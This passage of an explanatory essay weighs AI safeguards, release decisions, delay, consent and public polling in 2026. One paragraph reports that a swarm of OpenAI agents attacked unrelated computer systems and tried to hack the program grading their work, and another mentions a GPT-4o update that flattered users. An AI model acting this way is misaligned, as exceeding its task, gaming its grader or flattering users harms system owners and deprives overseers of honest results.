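Sam Altman told Stanford students in 2024 that he did not care whether OpenAI spent $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it could "figure out a way to pay the bills", Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*. ChatGPT helped attract money on that scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, describes ChatGPT's launch as the start of an investment boom in which Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold in 2023.

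But customers paid for only part of the research. Epoch AI estimates from news reports that Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent about $9.7 billion. The computing needed to serve customers cost about $2.7 billion. Before staff pay, that left at most $1.8 billion towards the $4.1 billion it spent on training models. Investors covered the rest, presumably because they expected sales to grow.

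Most of Anthropic's sales are to businesses. According to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the company's share prospectus, usage-based charges made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and came mainly from companies. Subscriptions, including business plans, brought in the other 20%, or $3.2 billion. OpenAI has relied much more on consumers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg in October 2024 that consumer subscriptions provided about 75% of its revenue.

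Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Losing every subscription for six months would have cost it about 2.5% of its cash. It then raised another $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay 2026).

Anthropic cannot fund itself with this money for long, because it has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of its revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. A developer that held back all its new models for a year might well have to cut research. An age check or a crisis alert should cost far less, because the model stays on sale, although a limit on heavy use could hurt a company whose heaviest users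 are the most likely to pay.

Serving the public also uses resources. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing to run its models for users and $4 billion on training and research, according to reports collected by Epoch AI. Revenue from paying users covers some of this spending, but serving free users and trying to keep people talking take chips and engineers that research could use. Anthropic records the computing that free users consume as a marketing expense. OpenAI put work into building the GPT-4o update that flattered people, and more into undoing it, without bringing any cure closer.

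### What developers learn from users

Altman told the same students that OpenAI releases "imperfect products" but has "a very tight feedback loop". He contrasted this with building AGI "in a basement" while the rest of the world can't see what is coming. OpenAI's improved responses to users in distress suggest that the feedback is useful.

Developers also need many conversations to find rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a test of 300,000 has a 95% chance. But ChatGPT has so many users that releasing a model to one in a thousand of them would produce 300,000 conversations within a week. The need for feedback is a good reason to release a model to a small group first, but not to release it to everyone at once or to children. Someone also has to look for the fault, since users often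 give a thumbs-up to replies that harm them.

Most of what developers learn from users is about chatbots. Users' messages show how people phrase requests and where the model fails, which may make later models more useful in general, but even a very large number of requests to shorten emails won't show researchers which molecule stops a tumour.

Recent progress seems to depend more on what happens inside the companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If these figures are about right, Anthropic gets much of its speed by using its own models for research, which it could do without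 selling them.

Safety researchers need advanced models too. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down in 2023 to study the risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are full of useful lessons. Both are arguments for building advanced models, but they don't show that the public has to use them, because researchers can study a model that hasn't been released.

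Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons, one of which was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He notes that nobody was hurt. Developers learned something important from the incident without any chatbot user being harmed.

### Time to adapt

OpenAI argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because people need time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write laws. Altman made a similar point at Stanford, saying that "AI and surprise don't go well together". The argument has merit, because voters and legislators had paid little attention to language models before ChatGPT and would have found it hard to prepare for something they had never used.

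However, ChatGPT's launch also set off the investment boom, which probably brought transformative AI closer. Suppose that without ChatGPT the public would have taken notice in 2027 and transformative AI would have arrived in 2040, leaving 13 years to prepare. If ChatGPT drew attention in 2022 but moved the arrival to 2030, society would get only eight years. Nobody knows the real dates, but the example shows that two of the arguments for release conflict, because revenue and investment that speed up AI also leave people less time to adapt to it.

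Competition also affects how companies release their models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 partly because market pressure left no time to use more. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

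Someone who is sure that advanced AI will be safe would welcome a faster race because cures would arrive sooner. Whether or not a faster race is good, ChatGPT's launch can't be undone. A company deciding today whether to add a safeguard will neither start nor stop the race, so we can infer little about the safeguard's effect from the large effect of that launch.

### A lead for careful developers

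If somebody is going to build transformative AI anyway, it may be better for a careful company to build it first, and a company without customers could not keep up. Anthropic was founded partly on a version of this idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes good practices attractive to its rivals. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

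Amodei admits that setting an example works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. He argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even the best practices so far are woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks it would have less influence there.

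A lead is most valuable if the company is willing to use it up by waiting, as in the late pause that Bostrom prefers. But the leading companies are close together, and even Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind them, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

This argument gives a developer little excuse for leaving out cheap safeguards. The reason to want a careful company in front is its care, so the argument weakens each time the company becomes less careful to stay ahead. Expensive safeguards are a harder case, since a company that adds one alone may fall behind. A law requiring every company to add it would remove most of that disadvantage, except against developers in other countries.

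### Public backlash

Harm to users can also delay the benefits by turning the public against AI. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A week later, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more capable AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

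The nonprofits and the protesters were mainly worried about future systems, so safer chatbots might not have satisfied either group. Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI from developing new models without approved guardrails is a clearer example of backlash against chatbots.

Even a small chance that a court will halt development matters. A 1% chance of a year-long halt amounts to an expected delay of 3.65 days. A safeguard that lowered the chance to 0.9% would cut the expected delay by almost nine hours. If adding the safeguard delayed research by less than that, the company would, on average, reach the benefits sooner with it.

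### Progress without public release

Some of AI's best scientific work did not involve chatbots. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, Google's AI lab DeepMind used a system called AlphaFold to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Biologists had worked on this problem for about 50 years, and a laboratory could spend months or years finding the shape of one protein. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

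DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had already determined, so it didn't need conversations with the public. The funding it needed came from Google, which makes most of its money from advertising. Biologists all over the world could use AlphaFold's predictions only because DeepMind released them for free, which is a different kind of release from making a chatbot public.

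AlphaFold shows that AI can help medicine without the public first accepting the harms of chatbots. It does not prove that developers can build transformative AI without chatbots, because it does only one job, and predicting a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug. General systems cost far more to build, and some share a model with a chatbot, as Microsoft's diagnostic tool does.

Anthropic provides a more recent test of how far progress depends on release. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that existing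 models stayed on sale and smaller-scale research continued. Amodei expects that research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks research would make up nearly all of it. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the project's model implies the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Lifland adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

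Waiting before using a new model for research could have a larger effect. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI). The table combines their results with Lifland's for the case where developers apply the wait to every new model.

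| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The training delay happens once, and researchers can run smaller experiments in the meantime. A wait applies to every generation of models, so its effects build up. Each wait adds less than the full 14 or 60 days, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't confirm them.

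A safeguard on a consumer product interrupts AI development much less than stopping a frontier training run does. If a six-week stop delays advanced AI by a few days, an age check that does not interrupt training should delay it by far less. Investors did not seem alarmed by the training stop. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of the effects of a longer delay.

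However, if developers keep their best models inside the company and use them to build better ones, the public sees only older models and gets less warning of what is coming. Regular reports by outside evaluators could provide some of that warning without a public release.

### How many lives a delay costs

Suppose advanced AI has a 50% chance of going well and would then prevent half of the world's 170,000 daily deaths. Each day's delay costs

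170,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 42,500 lives

If advanced AI would save 42,500 lives a day, then delaying it by 100/42,500 of a day, or about 3.4 minutes, would lose 100 lives. A safeguard that saves 100 lives in total would therefore lose more lives than it saves if it delayed advanced AI any longer than that.

That is a very short time. If 1% of a company's researchers spent a month building the safeguard and progress slowed in proportion, the delay would be about seven hours and would lead to nearly 13,000 deaths. This probably exaggerates the delay, because the company could hire other engineers, its research may depend more on chips than on people, and its rivals would keep working. But no forecaster can predict the arrival of transformative AI to within a few minutes, so someone who accepts these assumptions can't show that the safeguard is worthwhile just by arguing that the delay would be small.

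The calculation assumes that delay does nothing except postpone the benefits. Now suppose that a year's delay also gives researchers time to lower the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9%. With 8.2 billion people alive, each day of delay saves

8.2 billion × 0.01 / 365 ≈ 225,000 expected lives

Each day of delay saves about 182,500 lives, after subtracting the 42,500 lost by waiting. The seven-hour delay now saves a net total of about 55,000 lives, plus the 100 the safeguard was meant to save. Bostrom's timing rule makes the same kind of comparison in years of life.

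A small gain in safety is enough to justify a delay. A year's delay means about 15.5 million more deaths, or 0.19% of the world's population, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points. For a delay of two and a half days, the middle of the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's training pause, the required reduction in risk is about one chance in 77,000.

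The example counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 20 and leaves out everything AI might do besides preventing deaths. It also ignores future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case for delay. It is most useful for showing how much the result depends on whether the safeguard changes when advanced AI arrives. The 100 lives hardly affect the result if the safeguard changes that date by even a few hours, but they decide it if the safeguard has no effect on the date or if we have no more reason to expect a delay than a speedup.

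The answer depends on whether safeguards delay progress at all, and on whether delay makes AI safer. The evidence suggests that ordinary safeguards cause little or no delay. OpenAI introduced parental controls and distress alerts in 2025 and solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year later. Most of Anthropic's income does not depend on the public, and even stopping a training run seems to cause a delay of only days. This evidence can't rule out a delay of minutes or hours. But a safeguard could also save time by preventing lawsuits and bans, and nobody has shown that the delay exceeds the time saved.

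### Whether delay makes AI safer

Amodei now thinks that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would delay superintelligence by months, not years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says a 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

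The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research. Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together. The group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the delay would result in about 186 million deaths under the assumptions above. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered extinction risk by more than 2.3 percentage points.

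Amodei and his critics therefore agree that delay can improve safety but disagree about how much delay is needed. Their agreement is some evidence, since Amodei's company, Anthropic, gives up part of its lead by waiting, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Anthropic says it will use the time to tighten security around its model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model, and to move more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

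If one company waits and its rivals do not, transformative AI may arrive at almost the same time, and a less careful company may build it first. Delay is more likely to help if every leading developer slows down, or if the company that waits has a long enough lead. A safeguard that slightly slows one chatbot company would probably not add much safety through delay. The safeguard could even reduce safety if the company took researchers away from alignment to build it, which is a reason to have product engineers build age checks and crisis alerts.

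## Consent, fairness and public opinion

Suppose the benefits of transformative AI exceed the harms of chatbots, and accepting some harm brings the benefits closer. People could still object that those who bear the harm never agreed to it, that nobody compensates them, or that such calculations can justify almost anything.

### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family whose taxi reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible family would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks the family, whereas Sam Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous enough AI would put at risk.

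In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands the risks of a treatment and is free to refuse it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that this idea does not transfer well to projects that affect whole populations. If every person could veto a railway or a power station, nobody would build one. Hansson also thinks it is wrong to call something informed consent if people cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent rather than a veto for each person, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he calls the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population "a reasonable ask".

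Agreeing to one gamble is different from agreeing to a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he called his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

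The best reply to the objection about consent comes from Bostrom's comparison of advanced AI to risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and they did not choose to wait for better medicine. A government that holds back an AI able to cure them also decides about their lives without their consent. A worldwide vote would not solve this, because healthy people who have time to wait might outvote the dying. Since no option has everyone's consent, lack of consent cannot count only against going ahead.

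The deaths that occur each day show that delay needs a justification too. But most people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the patient will die without the operation, and certainly not because the operation might help someone else. People who die during a delay lose as much as anyone, but the survivors can still launch the AI next year, while nobody can reverse an extinction. The daily deaths are therefore a better argument for seeking people's consent soon than for proceeding without it.

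The objection changes when the risk falls on a chatbot's users, because each of them can refuse the product without stopping anyone else from using it. Individual consent becomes possible, and Hansson's problem mostly disappears. Adults accept risks from motorcycles and alcohol, and roughly half of American adults choose to use chatbots. These users have consented to some degree, while hardly anyone has consented to a risk of extinction.

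However, people can consent only to risks they understand and can weigh. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years when OpenAI first published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. Children cannot consent to serious risks by themselves, and a person who is losing touch with reality may be unable to see that a chatbot is making things worse. Many of the lawsuits concern such people, and others come from bystanders who never agreed to any risk.

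Chatbot users may have agreed to some risk of bad advice in return for help with an essay, for example, but they have not agreed to bear risks so that a later system can cure cancer. Volunteers in medical trials do accept risks for other people's benefit, but researchers must tell them so, an ethics committee reviews the plan first, and volunteers can leave at any time. A company that justifies harm to its users by pointing to future cures is treating them more like trial volunteers than customers, without offering the same protections.

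Clear warnings for adults and better protection for children would meet much of the consent objection to chatbots. The argument that delay causes deaths is weaker here, because a warning or an age check delays cures only if it slows research, and there is little evidence that it does. The risk of extinction has no equally simple remedy, since nobody can opt out of it.

### Compensation and fairness

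Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few people would object to such a change, but almost no new technology qualifies. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do.

Suppose that a chatbot gives each of a million users a benefit worth $100 and does $200,000 of damage to each of 100 other people. The benefits come to $100 million and the harms to $20 million, so the chatbot passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. If every user paid $20, the 100 victims would be fully compensated and every user would still be $80 better off. If the users pay nothing, the benefits still exceed the harms by five to one, but 100 people are each $200,000 worse off.

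Anyone who argues that AI's benefits outweigh its harms is claiming only that AI passes the weaker test. If the claim is true, the winners can afford to compensate the losers, so the claim is not an argument against compensation. The higher the ratio of benefits to harms, the easier compensation becomes. At the hundred-to-one ratio that Altman's remarks imply, compensating for all the harm would take 1% of the gains.

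The claim is not an argument against cheap safeguards either. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would prevent half of the damage in the example. A company that must pay for the damage would save $5 million overall by adding it, because it would avoid $10 million in payments. A company that does not have to pay would lose $5 million by adding it, and could defend leaving it out by truthfully saying that its product does five times as much good as harm.

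Hicks defended adopting improvements without compensating the people who lose from them. Electric lighting put candle makers out of business, and society did not pay each of them. If society had to trace and compensate every loser from every change, it would use up much of the gain and adopt far fewer improvements. Someone who loses from one change usually gains from many others, so after enough time almost everyone is better off.

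This argument is convincing for modest losses that fall on different people each time, but not for deaths, because no later improvement can compensate the person who died. For example, a teenager who died in 2025 will never receive a cancer treatment that AI helps to discover in 2035.

A defender could instead judge the exchange before anyone knows who will be harmed. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the average user valued chatbots at about $1,500 a year. US agencies value preventing a death at $13 million, so a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death from a chatbot would cost a user $13, and almost anyone should accept that exchange. But the risk varies from person to person, and if a chatbot raised it by one in 1,000 for someone in a severe crisis, the cost to that person would be $13,000. For someone who values chatbots as much as the average user does, the cost exceeds the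 benefit once the added risk is above about one in 8,700. Nobody knows the real risks, but an exchange that is good on average can still be bad for an identifiable group before any harm occurs.

American vaccine policy shows that a country can be confident in a product's benefits and still compensate the people it injures. Since 1988, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid people injured by routine vaccines without making them prove the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each dose funds the payments, at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Congress created the programme partly because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, so compensation helped keep vaccines available.

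A similar fund for chatbots would be harder to run. The vaccine programme uses a table of injuries that can follow particular vaccines within a set time, and nobody can yet write one for chatbots. Society also has a special reason to compensate people for vaccine injuries, because vaccination protects others and states often require it for schoolchildren. But if people must put up with chatbot harms for the sake of everyone's future health, the victims are in a rather similar position.

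### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Bostrom himself described a problem with comparing expected values in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to come back the next day with much more money. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the offer until the promised reward, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is one in a trillion, and the larger promise doesn't make him more doubtful, he has to hand the wallet over for a promised reward worth two trillion wallets if he simply maximises expected value.

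The underlying principle, which philosophers call fanaticism, holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is a prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit. Most people find this absurd. If it were true, a company could excuse any number of deaths by pointing to a remote possibility of a sufficiently wonderful future.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts the principle in "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2022). He imagines a donor who can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to speculative physics research. The research has a tiny chance of eventually making an astronomical number of happy lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice if the number of lives is large enough, because rejecting fanaticism leads to even stranger conclusions.

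His main argument starts with a guaranteed benefit. Reducing its probability by 1% while making the benefit a million times larger looks like an improvement, and so does each repetition of that trade. After 1,000 steps the probability is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, and after 2,000 steps it is about one in 540 million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the guaranteed benefit at the start. To avoid this conclusion, a person must either say that at some point no prize could make up for a slightly lower chance, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

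Wilkinson's argument makes it hard to dismiss tiny probabilities entirely, but they are a poor reason to accept deaths because they exist on both sides. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future raises the figure to ten billion. He gives the first figure serious weight but would not forbid a release on that basis alone.

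An argument that counts only living people and uses substantial probabilities largely avoids the problem. Bostrom's 2026 model uses risks such as 5%, 20% and 50%, and the possible benefit is limited. If 8.2 billion people each lived another 1,400 years, the total would be about 11 trillion years of life. Because the benefit is limited, a small enough chance of achieving it has almost no expected value.

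This does not fully avoid the problem, because 11 trillion years of life is still an enormous amount. A one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth about 11,000 years, roughly what 170 teenagers can expect to have left. A company could therefore argue for leaving out a life-saving age check by citing a one-in-a-billion chance that the check would prevent a good outcome. But there is also a remote chance that the check would prevent a scandal that ends in a ban on research. Without evidence that one of these chances is greater than the other, neither is a reason to ignore the lives the check would save.

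### The critique of longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live then. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised it in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inspired the race to build AGI, and they trace the movements' ideas to 20th-century eugenics.

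"The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, argues that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both help companies avoid responsibility for harming marginalised people today. It also argues that engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and that they should instead build tools with a clear, limited purpose.

Their critique is strongest against someone who weighs present deaths against trillions of possible future people, since almost any present harm looks negligible next to 10^16 lives. It mostly doesn't apply to arguments about people alive now. A 60-year-old with cancer can want faster research without any view on the far future. The origins of an idea also don't determine whether it is true. Opponents of rapid development don't need longtermism either. Häggström thinks longtermism has much in its favour but calls it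 "an impractical detour", because AI might kill people who are already alive.

Gebru and Torres's practical complaints remain relevant. A company can use the promise of a cure to avoid responsibility, whether it expects the cure in ten years or in a thousand. AlphaFold supports their preference for specialised tools. However, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 came from general models, so giving up general systems would also mean giving up some benefits.

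### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of AI's present harms and researchers who worry about catastrophe have often been hostile to each other. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls Aaronson's surprise at learning that the two communities "despise each other". One source of the hostility is the belief that the two groups compete for attention. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

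Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this belief in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter.

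Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

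The second experiment produced one contrary result. People who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A result that close deserves some weight, but in the larger third experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and too small to distinguish from chance.

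The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both kinds of harm, but weaker evidence about legislators and newspapers. A person can rate two risks as high without having to choose between them, but a committee that spends a day on extinction cannot spend the same day on teenagers' use of chatbots. The main analysis also concerns warnings of disaster, so it does not show whether promises of cures make people more tolerant of present harms.

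Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They found more concern when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want to slow AI because they fear extinction may mobilise more people by talking about present harms.

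### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. The first, in August 2024, covered 5,410 American adults. The second, from August to October 2024, covered 1,013 AI experts living in the United States.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
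|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

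The experts were people who had written papers for or presented at 21 AI conferences. Pew recruited members of the public at random and weighted their answers to match the population, but it had no reliable figures for weighting the experts, so the expert results describe only those who replied. The mix of men and women who replied could matter a good deal, because 63% of the male experts expected a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts.

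Experts may be more hopeful than the public because they know more about AI, or because they gain more from it. Three-quarters of them expected to benefit personally, so they poorly represent the people who might lose. But self-interest cannot explain all their answers, since they were sometimes more pessimistic than the public: 62% of experts expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Experts were also about as likely as the public to want more control and to worry that regulation would be too weak.

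### Polls from 2026

Americans remained more negative than positive about AI in 2026. Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found the same result in each. The table shows two of those surveys and a question from another Pew study, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Exact figures for the June survey come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

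| Survey | Sample and dates | Question | Negative | Positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 17–23 | Will AI's impact on society over the next 20 years be negative or positive? | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Quinnipiac, in Roser | 1,397 adults, March 19–23 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 22–28 | Does more AI in daily life make you feel more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 39% |

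The wording affects the size of the gap. Both Pew questions offered a middle answer, and many people chose it. In the June survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. When people had to choose between harm and good, far more gave a positive answer, but they were still a minority. Strong feelings were mostly negative too. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on that survey and adds that majorities see risks in AI while fewer people see benefits.

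Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, despite the lawsuits and the scientific breakthroughs. Answers to other questions have changed more recently. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), which covers a Pew survey of 5,273 adults on October 12–18, 2026, reports that a larger share than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Young adults accounted for much of the increase in concern about its effects on schools and the environment.

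In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, in which 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Almost everyone in that poll picked one of the three answers, yet the share saying "too fast" was close to Pew's, which suggests that it does not depend much on whether a poll lets people say they are unsure.

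*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten respondents to the same poll wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, while only about half considered promoting innovation highly important. This suggests that most people would accept somewhat slower progress for more safety, although respondents did not have to choose between these goals.

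Few Americans seem to want AI to stop altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that they wanted to slow its development but not end it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a poll that month in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The gap was much smaller in Pew's June survey, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Republicans may share the general unease but consider the risks less severe.

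YouGov uses a panel that anyone can join, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample, 3% agreed. On the pace of AI, though, TechRadar reports that 71% of YouGov's respondents thought it was developing too fast, which is fairly close to the other polls' results.

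In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but the question is worded so cautiously that someone who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", so the results are weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is.

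People judge chatbots more favorably when they think about their own use than when they think about AI's effect on people in general. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 49% of adults used chatbots. Of all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it, or about 61% and 10% of users. Similarly, 21% of adults said chatbots helped their own creativity and 11% said they hurt it. Yet in Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, about half expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively.

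People may overrate their own ability to use AI well, or they may be right that others use it badly. The questions also differ, since one is about chatbots now and the other is about AI's future effect on society. A user can be satisfied with chatbots and, without contradiction, think that AI is bad for the country, so the popularity of chatbots is not evidence that the public accepts the harms.

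### What polls can show about consent

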